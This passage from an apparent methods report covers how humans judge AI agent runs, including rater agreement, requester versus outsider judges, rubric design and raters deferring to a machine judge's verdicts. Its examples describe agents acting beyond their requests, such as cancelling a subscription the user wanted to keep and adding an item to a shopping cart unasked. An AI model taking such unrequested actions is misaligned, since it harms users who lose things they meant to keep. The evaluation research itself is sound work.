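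These figures measure agreement about what caused a failure, not about whether the agent succeeded, because the raters already knew that every run had failed. The raters also had a precise definition of the cause, which was the earliest action that the agent took while the task could still be completed and never undid. They could test any suspected step against this definition by going back through the record. Im's raters had no comparable test for whether an agent had broken a policy.

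The table lists the agreement between people in these studies. For phone agents, the kappa is the estimate explained above.

| Question | Study | Runs | Raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the web agent achieve the goal? | Lù and colleagues; kappa from Li | 84 with two labels | 2 per run, from a team of 6 | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| Did the phone agent complete the task? | Wang and colleagues | 931 | 2 to 4 per run, from a team of 9 | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
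| Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly? | Im | 120 | 2 | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Was it right to change the data or leave it alone? | Im | 120 | 2 | 75.0% | 0.477 |
| Did it keep to the policy? First round | Im | 120 | 2 | 65.0% | 0.317 |
| Did it keep to the policy? After the meeting | Im | 120 | 2 | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Where and how did a failed run go wrong? | Hu and colleagues | from a set of 619 | team of 10 | up to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |

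### Why the figures differ

In the table, agreement falls as questions require more judgment, but the studies also differ in many other ways, some of which could produce the same pattern.

Easier tasks could explain why agreement on success was higher for web and phone agents than for Im's customer-service agents. Im also chose the 120 runs partly by how the automatic evaluators had disagreed about them, so the sample may contain more contentious runs than a random sample would. This selection alone might account for the gap between 0.78 and 0.686, but it cannot explain the differences in agreement between Im's three questions, because the raters answered all three about the same runs.

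The mix of good and bad runs also affects how often raters agree. In the phone study, success rates ranged from 14 per cent for one agent on one set of tasks to 89 per cent for another agent on a different set. The runs probably included many clear failures and clear successes, which may have raised the overall agreement figure, as the direct answers did in the study of the virtual character.

Another possibility is that raters agree when the final result is easy to see. Im's data only partly support this. Both raters had a list of every change to the database, but they still disagreed about whether the agent should have acted as it did, more often for some kinds of mistake than for others. In 11 runs, according to the final labels, the agent made a change when it should have made none. The raters had independently agreed on the commitment question for 10 of those. The other 42 wrong decisions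 included required changes that never happened and changes with the wrong content or timing. By the reconstructed counts, the raters had agreed on only half of them.

Some of those disputes probably came from gaps in the instructions. In seven runs, a customer fully confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent made it. The raters had no rule for this case until they met to settle their disagreements, when they added one saying that the agent still had to make the change. Together with the high agreement about the causes of failure, this suggests that agreement depends more on having a clear test for the right answer than on how hard the question sounds. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one pair of raters and a comparison between studies with different tasks.

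The raters' backgrounds probably raised agreement in all of these studies. Lù and colleagues used people who research web agents, Wang and colleagues used graduate students at their own institution, Hu and colleagues used graduate researchers in AI, and Im did the rating with a colleague. Such people share assumptions about what an agent is for and what counts as a reasonable attempt. Raters from outside these groups might well agree less. But Im and the colleague had a kappa of 0.31 despite their shared background, which also does not explain why they agreed on one question and not on another.

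Finally, a study can report high agreement because disputed runs were dropped before it was calculated. Im avoids this by calculating agreement from the original labels. Wang and colleagues had raters discuss disputed runs, but their 88.4 per cent must reflect labels from before that discussion, since afterwards the raters would have agreed on everything. The web figure is less certain because Li excluded annotations that the experts had marked as unsure, and a second expert would be most likely to differ on those runs. The sample is so small that if six disputed runs had been dropped, the true agreement would be 75 out of 90, or 83 per cent.

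### What the studies do not sample

The agents in the studies of task success are old by the standards of late 2026. Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, and Im used two versions of GPT-4.1. Hu and colleagues included stronger agents, but 482 of their 619 failed runs came from the three weakest.

The failures of better agents may be harder to recognize. Li found that, across 35 coding agents, three automatic judges were more likely to accept failed work from agents with higher success rates, even among failures on the same task. The average rank correlation was 0.82. Li measured failure by whether the code passed its tests, and the result concerns automatic judges, so it does not show that people are fooled in the same way. But the figures for human raters come mostly from weaker agents, and people may agree less about the more convincing failures of strong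 ones.

Better agents would also lower kappa even if raters stayed just as accurate, as in Ana and Ben's lopsided batch. If two raters are each right 94 per cent of the time, kappa is about 0.77 when half the runs succeed. It falls to about 0.64 when 85 per cent succeed, which was GPT 5.5's success rate on the desktop tasks Hu and colleagues used, and to about 0.39 when 95 per cent succeed. A team that tests a strong agent on ordinary tasks should therefore not expect to match the published kappas.

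None of these studies asked the person who wanted the task done. In Im's study, a language model played the customers, and the phone agents worked on emulated devices without real users' accounts. Raters could compare a run with a written task, a policy or a list of requirements, but had no requester to ask if the wording left something open. The figures therefore measure how well people agree on whether an agent completed a task as written, not how often they would be right about what a requester meant.

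## Choosing who judges: the person who asked or someone else

A project that labels real users' runs can ask the users themselves, ask experts in the subject of the task, or hire outsiders and train them to label runs. In the case of the cancelled subscriptions, the user knows she opens her tax program every spring. An accountant doesn't know her habits, but does know that people use tax software once a year and may need their old returns. An outsider knows only the request and the record of the run, but will go through two hundred steps if paid to, which the user probably won't do.

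The user is the obvious person to ask about what she meant, but her label can be wrong. She may read "four unused subscriptions cancelled" in the agent's closing message and approve without noticing that the tax program was one of the four. She may talk herself into accepting a result because undoing it would be a nuisance, or judge it by a wish she formed only after seeing it. The best place to start is research on search engine evaluation, which has for decades compared the judgments of people who asked with those of people who didn't.

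### Evidence from search engines

To compare search engines, researchers write a set of search topics and have people judge which documents are relevant to each one. An engine scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top of its results. The person who wrote a topic is much like a requester, because they know what they were looking for.

For each topic in TREC-4, NIST, the US standards agency that organizes the TREC search evaluations, had the topic's author and two other people judge the documents. Voorhees compared their judgments in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. When two judges were compared, both chose only 42 to 49 per cent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. But the choice of judge hardly affected how the search engines ranked. *Kendall's tau* measures the similarity of two rankings, and is 1 if they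 put every pair of engines in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, report values of 0.89 to 0.95 for TREC-4 and TREC-6. At 0.89, two rankings disagree on the order of about one pair of engines in eighteen.

Palotti and colleagues also recount Lesk and Salton's explanation for the same pattern in an earlier study. Judges disagreed mainly about borderline documents, and the differences averaged out over many searches. If the same is true of agents' runs, outsiders' labels may be good enough for ranking agents even if many of them are wrong. They would be less useful for training an agent or checking an automatic judge, where each label matters.

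The outsiders in TREC-4 were TREC assessors, so the experiment is weak evidence about less experienced people. In *Relevance assessment* (2008), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues separated the effect of writing the topic from the effect of expertise. Their searches came from *The CSIRO enterprise search test collection* (2007), which is based on the work of science communicators at CSIRO, Australia's national research organization. "Gold" judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were non-experts who had not written them either.

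The three groups agreed little about individual documents. The table shows how similarly their labels ranked the engines on 33 topics, using two measures of search quality. Palotti and colleagues report the tau values, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Judges compared | Tau, first measure | Tau, second measure | Pairs of engines that change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2 to 3% |
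| Gold and bronze | 0.73 | 0.66 | 14 to 17% |

Experts could therefore stand in for the people who asked when the purpose was to rank search engines, but non-experts were a poorer substitute. This may not carry over to personal requests. A science communicator can often work out what another one needs for a job, but expertise doesn't help anyone work out which streaming service a stranger still watches.

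Expertise also helps less if the expert answers the wrong question. Palotti and colleagues studied health searches by people who had seen pictures or videos of a medical condition. One person shown a case of scabies searched for "itchy lumps skin". Medical students paid 20 euros an hour judged whether each web page supported the correct diagnosis. Unpaid medical students, who judged pages in class with little time and no training, tended to go by the words of the search. Replacing the paid students' labels with the unpaid students' gave a tau of 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the measure of search quality, while using laypeople's labels gave 0.67 to 0.75. The unpaid students' medical knowledge therefore gave them no consistent advantage over laypeople, though the time limit may explain some of this. Still, a project has to tell both experts and outsiders whether to judge the words of a request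 or the need behind them.

### People who judge their own searches

People who write test topics may not need the answers. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) instead collected searches that 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, had recently done or were about to do. For each of 16 of these searches, the owner and five other participants judged the same 15 documents. The others could read the owner's account of what the search was for and what would count as relevant.

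On average, an outsider gave the same label as the owner 79 per cent of the time (84 per cent for questions with a single answer and 75 per cent for open-ended ones). The majority vote of the five outsiders also matched the owner on 79 per cent of documents, so using five outsiders instead of one brought the label no closer to the owner's. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.526 among the outsiders and 0.545 with the owner included, so owners disagreed with outsiders no more than outsiders disagreed with each other. Outsiders who knew more about the subject did not match the owner more often, but this is a weak test of expertise because most outsiders rated their knowledge at the bottom of the scale.

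The owners were more confident than the outsiders, but some were unsure whether to judge by what they had really wanted or by the description they had written. Some considered whether a page told them anything new, which an outsider could not have known. One participant accepted a page because it seemed useful, even though it lacked the film release dates the search was for. A requester who did the same with an agent's run would be judging whether the result was useful to her rather than whether it was what she had meant.

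There is some evidence that people who make a request judge the results better than others do. In Chouldechova and Mease's *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, people supplied searches they had recently made and judged the results. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, by Sakai, Tao and colleagues, reports that these people were more reliable than others at choosing the better of two pages of results.

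Sakai and colleagues found many mistakes in their own labels. Seven of them wrote 50 topics about things they wanted to know and judged about 200 documents for each topic. Students and professional labellers judged the same documents, and both groups marked more of them as relevant than the researchers did. The researchers then looked again at documents that they had rejected and the outsiders had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant after all. Knowing that others had accepted these documents may have swayed them. Even so, they concluded that motivated outsiders are worth hiring alongside the people who wrote the topics, because each group can catch mistakes the other misses.

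### Judging what someone else felt

Judging what another person had in mind is harder than checking whether a web page gives a film's release date. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social-media posts from the 123 people who had written them. The writers labelled each of their own posts with the emotions it expressed, using a list of 27, or marked it neutral. Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post using the same list.

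The researchers compared each author's labels with the majority label of the strangers and, separately, with that of the models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Averaged across the list of emotions, strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author found 29 per cent of the emotions that authors reported, compared with 24 per cent for strangers who differed on at least two of these traits. The models found 50 per cent, and the emotions they named were correct about as often as the strangers' were. The posts must therefore have contained some clues that the strangers missed.

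These kappas can't be used to predict how well people will judge agents, because raters had 28 labels to choose from and most posts, unlike requests, aren't written for someone else to act on. The labels people gave their own posts may also be imperfect, since some posts were up to a year old. But the difference between the two groups of strangers, though small, is a reason to choose raters who resemble the users. Graduate students in AI may misread requests from people who live and work differently.

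Telling outsiders to imagine they are the user may not help much. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with a language model and rated the conversation. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the 314 conversations as if they had been the user. In one conversation about moving house, the user's preference score was 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, with alpha below 0.25 on every question. The chats had no task to complete, so outsiders had less to check than they would in an agent's run.

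### Satisfied users and failed tasks

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the problem of judging agents, but neither had a real requester judge the work. In PersonaCUABench, a language model plays the user. It receives a full account of what the user needs, writes a request in character and later rates the agent's work from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues had two people rate the same 990 outputs without seeing that account. They then compared these ratings with those of the simulated user and an outside judge, the same language model in a different role.

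The two human raters agreed more with the outside judge (weighted kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44), but the outside judge was worse at telling successful runs from failed ones. On tasks that required changing something on a website, it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The simulated user did so 62 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent after seeing what had changed on the site. Agreement with human raters was therefore a poor guide to which automatic rater to trust. Knowing the full need cannot explain the simulated user's advantage, since the outside judge also had the original instruction.

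The ratings also depended heavily on what the simulated users saw. When they saw only the agent's answer and the pages it had left open, they thought it had done what they asked in 56 per cent of 800 failed runs. After they saw what had changed on the site, the figure fell to 27 per cent.

The second look also introduced an error. In 138 runs, the agent correctly stopped early because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review. The simulated users at first considered 62 per cent of these runs done, but only 7 per cent after seeing that nothing on the site had changed. Their instructions still included the original task, which was to submit something. A real person might also forget asking for a draft, but an experiment with simulated users cannot show how often that happens. Li and colleagues say that simulated satisfaction cannot replace feedback from real users.

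The other study, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), tested whether satisfaction is a sign of success. Three lay raters scored 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, giving them at least 5 out of 7. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5 per cent) and in 57.3 per cent of all 150, so a rater's satisfaction was no evidence that the customer had got what they wanted.

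That failure rate comes from only forty conversations, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 71 per cent. But the correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations was −0.147, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely. The raters were consistent, with an alpha of 0.79, and their labels may well have been a valid measure of how pleasant the conversations were, but not of success. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness were no better at measuring success. A polite agent may get high marks for everything. Among the agents that Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately weakened, the highest human rating went to one whose conversation broke off in the middle of the task.

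A language model did better when it was shown the customer's goal and the agent's actions and asked whether the agent had resolved the problem within the policy. In a larger set of conversations, the agent failed in 40.2 per cent overall but in only 20.0 per cent of those this model accepted. The agent failed in 32.7 per cent of those accepted by a model that judged satisfaction without seeing the goal or the actions. The better-informed model was also asked a more suitable question, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference. On the 150 conversations that people rated, the improvement was only modest, as the agent had failed in 30 of the 63 that the better-informed model accepted.

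The people in GAUGE were outsiders judging satisfaction, so the result does not show that real requesters judge success poorly. None of the comparisons described here has real requesters and outsiders label the same agent runs. The comparisons suggest that outsiders will miss some intentions and that requesters will miss some failures, but they don't measure how often either happens.

### Matching the rater to the question

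Each question should go to whoever has the evidence to answer it. For intent match, the requester should say what she meant, preferably before she sees the result, and someone else should check what the agent did.

| Question | Who should answer it | What they need to see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do what the words say? | A trained outsider | The request, the record and the final state | The words allow several readings |
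| Did it do what the requester meant? | The requester states the intention; an outsider compares it with the result | The choices the agent faced; then the final state | The requester never considered the case |
| Did it act well on the way? | A domain expert, or an outsider with written rules | The full record, up to each decision | The expert applies personal standards |
| Is the requester better off? | An expert on the consequences, and the requester on how much they matter | What happened afterwards | The harm has not appeared yet |

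For the subscriptions, the project would show the user a list of all her recurring charges before telling her what the agent had cancelled. She would mark each one "cancel", "keep" or "hadn't thought about it". Without the third option, she would have to invent an intention on the spot. The list can still prompt her to think of things she had not considered when she wrote the request, so the project should ask her soon after the request and keep her first answers.

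An outsider then compares her answers with the cancellations shown on the services' own pages, not with the agent's closing message. The run fails on intent match if she marked the tax program "keep", even if she later says she is glad to save the money, and passes if she marked it "cancel", even if an accountant thinks that was a mistake. The accountant can judge whether three months without a sign-in was a sensible test for tax software, and whether losing access to old returns would cause her trouble. Her satisfaction with the result is also worth recording, but as a separate label.

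Many projects can't reach the requester for every run, but outsiders can work from a written statement of what the requester wanted. Sakai and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such statements, written by experts, improved non-experts' judgments of search results. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats the older search experiments on a newer collection, notes that many topics now come with no description, so judges are free to interpret what the searcher wanted. Even with a statement, it is still necessary to ask the requester, because the outsiders in Wakeling's study had detailed descriptions from the owners and still disagreed with them on about a fifth of documents.

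A project with limited access to its users should therefore ask a random sample of them about their own runs, and have outsiders label the same runs separately. That would show how often outsiders approve runs like the one that cancelled the tax program. Asking only users who complained would not show this, because a user might not notice the cancellation, and so wouldn't complain, until spring.

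## Writing criteria that raters can apply

A *rubric* tells raters what to look for by splitting the judgment into criteria that they score separately. Rosset and colleagues developed a detailed method for writing rubrics while building an automatic judge for web agents. A language model writes and scores their rubrics, but people could easily make the same mistakes it does. The researchers roughly estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the judge's gains in agreement with human labels.

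### Deriving the criteria from the request

The first step is to write the criteria from the request alone, before anyone looks at a run. In an early version of the judge, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. A person who has just watched an agent look up sign-in dates might write "checks sign-in dates before cancelling" without asking whether that was the right test.

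The model also added requirements that weren't in the request. One user asked the agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The original rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent failed with 5 points out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 once those three criteria were removed.

Rosset and colleagues now forbid criteria about anything the user did not ask for. Applied strictly, that rule would also exclude needs too obvious to mention. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such needs. For each of its 77 everyday tasks, at least three people agree on what the user would expect, stated or not. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on preparing for the cold, and someone who wants to buy a cabin for short-term rental needs to know whether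 local rules allow it. Four leading agents lost points for missing an unstated need on about one rubric component in six, so including these needs has a large effect on scores.

Raters could judge the tax program differently under the two approaches, because the user never wrote "keep anything I open once a year". A better test for intent match is whether the requester would say that a result without the feature was not what she had asked for. The user would say so about losing her tax program, but the music fan probably wouldn't about a missing Spotify link. Rubric writers can only guess the answer unless they ask the requester, and a wrong guess adds another invented requirement to the rubric.

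A draft rubric also needs testing. Huang and colleagues tested theirs on good and bad pilot results and revised it until it accepted valid alternatives and penalized known failures. For *iOSWorld*, a test of phone agents, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had people carry out all 175 candidate tasks by hand and had to correct 44 of them, in some cases because a criterion referred to something that could never happen in the app. After the pilot, the rubric should stay fixed. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes "criteria drift", in which raters refine their standards as they work, so early and late labels may reflect different standards.

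### Counting each mistake once

If criteria overlap, an agent can lose points twice for one mistake. For example, a rubric might have one criterion for identifying the right neighbourhood and another for searching for hotels there. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points on both, even if its hotel search was faultless. Rosset and colleagues avoid this by judging each criterion on the information the agent had at that step. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

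This is fair for the process label only. The user still received the wrong person's net worth, so the outcome is a failure.

Another solution is to skip any criterion that depends on one the agent has failed. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing agents that build websites, and gave no credit for skipped checks. It applied two rules to the same websites. Under the strict rule, a single faulty detail in one feature blocked every check that depended on that feature. This lowered agents' scores by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with running all the checks. Under the softer rule, which blocked later checks only if more than half the details were wrong, the drop was 0.6 points.

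Some criteria apply only sometimes. One user asked an agent to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to say if there were no flights. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for checking flights in both directions and 4 for the price. If there were no flights, an agent that correctly said so would earn 9 points out of 13, or 69 per cent, below the 80 per cent that Rosset and colleagues require for a good process label. They therefore make the price criterion conditional on there being flights. If the condition isn't met, they leave that criterion out of both the points earned and the points possible, so the agent gets 9 out of 9.

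### Judging the outcome and the side effects

The outcome label depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user would care about the main purpose of the request and overlook small differences, such as $5.95 rounded to $6. They also assume that a user who asks for a restaurant table through Resy would not mind if the agent booked it through OpenTable, unless the request says otherwise.

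This test gives raters a shared point of view and stops a pedantic rater from failing good work. But it also has them judge on behalf of an imaginary user instead of the person who made the request. A user with credit to spend at Resy would have meant Resy, but raters who picture a typical diner will still pass a run that used another service.

Changing the definition of success can change many labels. Rosset and colleagues had an expert apply their own guidelines to 30 finished runs that the raters for AGENTREWARDBENCH had marked as successes, and the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the user wanted the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert reviewed only runs marked as successes, so the review does not show how many failures would have become successes.

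No rubric written in advance can list everything an agent might do unasked, so Rosset and colleagues check each run again for side effects alone. One user wanted to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. The rubric had no criterion about carts, so only the separate check could catch this.

A rubric for "cancel the subscriptions I'm not using" might look like this:

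| Criterion | Label | When it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled every service the user had given up | Outcome | Always | The user's own list, and the services' account pages |
| Every service she wanted to keep is still active | Outcome | Always | The same |
| The agent's test for "not using" suited each service | Process | Always | The record up to each cancellation |
| The agent asked before cancelling something hard to restore | Process | If cancelling could lose data or a special price | The cancellation page, and the agent's messages |
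| The agent changed nothing else | Both | Always | A separate check of the whole run |

Raters also need to know what counts as evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) instructs them to mark a criterion as met only if something in the run shows that it was. A plan to do something is not enough, and if a criterion has several mandatory parts, all of them must be met. One annotator for Rosset and colleagues at first credited an agent for listing services at UPS pick-up points because they sounded like normal UPS services, although none appeared in the screenshots.

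The last step before labelling is practice. Rosset and colleagues gave their outside annotators ten practice runs with reference labels. It is unclear how much this training helps. Jang and colleagues found that people agreed less with the study's automatic judge on 64 later runs (kappa 0.49 and 0.60 for two agents) than on the original runs (0.77). They attribute this partly to the lack of the rater calibration they had used the first time. This is weak evidence, because the later runs came from different agents and the samples were small.

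### When raters see the machine's verdict

The practised annotators then labelled 106 runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B, for the CUAVerifierBench dataset. At least two people judged each run. They first saw the request, the unscored rubric and the run. Then they saw the automatic judge's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. The table shows how well the annotators agreed with each other on the 103 runs with two raters.

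| Judgment | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 | not collected | not collected |

Even with a rubric and practice, two people judging the outcomes of 103 runs had a kappa of 0.57 (95 per cent interval roughly 0.41 to 0.73), compared with about 0.77 for raters in the earlier web and phone studies. They agreed less on process than on outcome, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is more subjective. Im's two raters showed a similar pattern when they judged customer-service agents.

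Annotators agreed with the machine much more after seeing its verdict. Kappa between their combined outcome label and the machine's rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure on runs that the machine had labeled as failures.

Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the machine caught errors people had missed, and some of their examples support this. In one run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn but never gave it to the user, as anyone can confirm by reading the final answer. The annotators also did not always adopt the machine's verdict. Their combined labels differed from the machine's on about 22 runs before they saw its verdicts and still differed on about 10 afterwards.

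But 33 of the 34 changes were towards the machine's verdict, and people can defer to a machine when it is wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that suggestions from a language model influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. CUAVerifierBench had no comparison group that took a second look without seeing the verdict, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed anyway. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, had a similar second stage and warns against treating its results as independent agreement.

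This matters for the claim that the automatic judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The claim compares a kappa of 0.58 between the judge and the annotators with 0.53 to 0.57 among the annotators, but the annotators had seen the judge's verdict before giving the labels used for the 0.58. Before they saw it, the judge agreed with them less (0.39) than they agreed with each other (0.57). Even then, they were using a rubric that the judge had written, so they could have overlooked the same things it did.

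If the machine judge caught real mistakes, the labels raters gave after seeing its verdicts may be better for scoring agents than their earlier labels. The later labels still can't be used to test the judge, because it helped produce them. A project should keep both sets and report agreement using the earlier one. It could also show raters some verdicts that are known to be wrong. Raters who reject those and accept the correct ones are probably checking the evidence.

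### Separate criteria or one verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether breaking a judgment into criteria raises agreement, though it seems likely to. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), people who rated an agent's overall progress agreed with an alpha of 0.466, while two people who judged separate criteria agreed perfectly, but on only 12 criteria. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing agents, seven people judged 600 checklist items with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73.

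Other rubrics produced less agreement. Two raters for *TraceDance* (2026) agreed on 81 per cent of pass/fail verdicts, but they passed only about one response in six, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa is 0.31. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 between people on checklist items. On one criterion, raters had difficulty deciding whether a detail was "sufficiently supported", which the rubric did not define. Raters have the same problem with a vague criterion as with a vague overall question.

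*iOSWorld* reports agreement on both overall verdicts and individual criteria for the same runs, though between people and an automatic judge rather than among people. Four people each graded a different part of 128 runs. They agreed with the judge on 89 per cent of overall verdicts (kappa 0.77) and 86 per cent of 1,094 criteria (kappa 0.69), so agreement was slightly higher on overall verdicts. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to chance agreement, which is higher for the criteria because agents met two thirds of them. Calculated from these figures, chance agreement explains only about 0.02 of the 0.08 difference in kappa.

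Agreement on criteria varied less from one annotator to another (0.67 to 0.72) than agreement on overall verdicts (0.64 to 0.92). But each annotator gave only 26 to 47 overall verdicts and more than 200 criterion scores, so the verdict figures would vary more by chance alone. Agreement also depended partly on the type of criterion. The judge and the annotators agreed on all 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed on 15 per cent of those about what the agent reported.

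For *EverydayBench*, two people scored 72 rubric components from 1 to 5, with a weighted kappa of 0.642, and 0.570 in a second comparison. They agreed more (0.81 and 0.89) on whether a web page supported an agent's claim, which is a narrower question. Huang and colleagues did not ask people for an overall verdict, but they compared automatic judges with and without a rubric. When each judge scored the same 50 runs five times, the single overall scores varied by 4.5 percentage points and the rubric-based scores by 2.6. Averaging may explain most of the difference. A rubric has about four components, and if their errors were independent, averaging them would reduce 4.5 points to about 2.2.

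The researchers also planted 472 faults, such as a changed price or a link to the wrong page. The judge without a rubric caught 81 per cent of them, and adding the rubric raised this only to 83 per cent. A judge that also compared each claim with the cited page caught 91 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of unaltered claims.

Separate criteria show where a run went wrong and what raters disagree about, which a single verdict can't. This is a better reason to use them than hoping that raters will agree more.

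### When separate scores reflect one impression

Raters may score several criteria separately without judging each one separately. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 people online to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and kept the ratings from 117 raters. Four to eight raters scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport, taking the point of view of the person looking for a film.

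The reliability of a single rater's score ranged from 0.12 for "humanness" to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Even for accuracy and satisfaction, about 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between conversations. Averaging the scores of about five raters raised reliability to between 0.41 and 0.69.

These figures come from a model that separately estimates how much the conversations differ, how much raters differ in strictness, and how much variation is left over. Müller and colleagues also report a simpler model, in which reliability is zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, and they attribute this to differences in strictness. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figures of 0.12 to 0.30 already count differences in strictness as error. A model that lumps all error together should therefore give similar results, as it does for the remaining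 quality, transparency, where both models give 0.22. The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model, and it would be unwise to rely on them.

Scores for different qualities also tended to rise and fall together. Thirteen of the 18 qualities formed three closely related groups, one of which combined satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy. Müller and colleagues call this a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences the scores for specific qualities. Some of the overlap may be real, since well-chosen recommendations deserve high marks for both accuracy and usefulness. The other five qualities, including rapport and humanness, seemed more distinct. But this may be because they include the four least reliable qualities, and scores that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything.

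An agent's confident closing message could create the same halo effect, raising its scores for accuracy, care and completeness. A project can test for this by giving different criteria to different raters. If scores on two criteria are less closely related when different people give them than when one person gives both, the halo effect explains some of the overlap. It probably affects criteria that raters can look up, such as whether a subscription is still active, less than impressions like rapport.

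### How a tighter rubric can miss the intent

A criterion can make raters agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose raters keep disagreeing about whether tax software is an unused subscription, so their project adds a rule that a subscription counts as unused if the user hasn't signed in for three months. In 20 of the project's 100 runs, the agent cancelled something that the user opens once a year and wanted to keep. Before the rule, each rater tried to work out what the user meant and was right 85 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two raters would agree on about 75 runs. Under the rule, they agree on all 100 but are wrong about those 20, so accuracy falls to 80 per cent, which no agreement coefficient would reveal.

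Precise criteria can produce very high agreement. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people used a written criterion for each case to judge whether agents had acted safely, and they gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 runs. This shows that they could apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria need a separate check. The reference labels for practice runs also need checking, because if a label is wrong, every rater trained on it learns the same mistake.

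Some projects also don't let raters correct a bad rule. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) had three psychologists score runs "strictly according to the rubric as written", without adding or changing criteria. This keeps standards consistent across raters, but a rater who notices that a rule gives the wrong answer must still apply it. The form in *TraceDance* lets raters flag problems with the rubric, such as ambiguous wording. For intent match, a useful flag would be "this run passes the rubric, but I doubt it's what the user meant".

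To find mistakes that raters don't notice and so can't flag, a project can ask a random sample of requesters whether the agent did what they meant. It should compare their answers with the labels raters assign using the rubric, before and after each change to the rules. If raters agree with each other more after a change but match the requesters less often, the project should undo it.

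## Splitting the variation among raters, tasks and criteria

An agreement coefficient cannot show whether raters disagree because one is stricter than the others or because they have different opinions of particular runs. Adjusting for strictness would correct only the first kind of disagreement, so a project needs to know how much each kind contributes.

*Generalizability theory* is the usual way to find out. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam introduced it in 1963 for psychological and educational tests, and Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues developed it at length in a 1972 book. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later full account, and the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) still treats the theory as one of three main theories of reliability.

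The theory starts from the fact that someone else could have rated the run. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), a review of the field, quotes the 1972 book's description of a score as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A run's *universe score* is the average score it would get across all the raters and criteria the project would accept. The closer an actual score is to that average, the more useful it is.

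Raters, tasks and criteria are *facets*, or sources of variation in the measurement. A *G study* estimates how much of the total variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets. These amounts are called *variance components*. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The raters judged each survivor similarly (a component of 0.27), but a survivor's score depended heavily on who had done the interview (1.82, almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors). Checking only whether the raters agreed would have missed the interviewer effect, which was the largest source of error.

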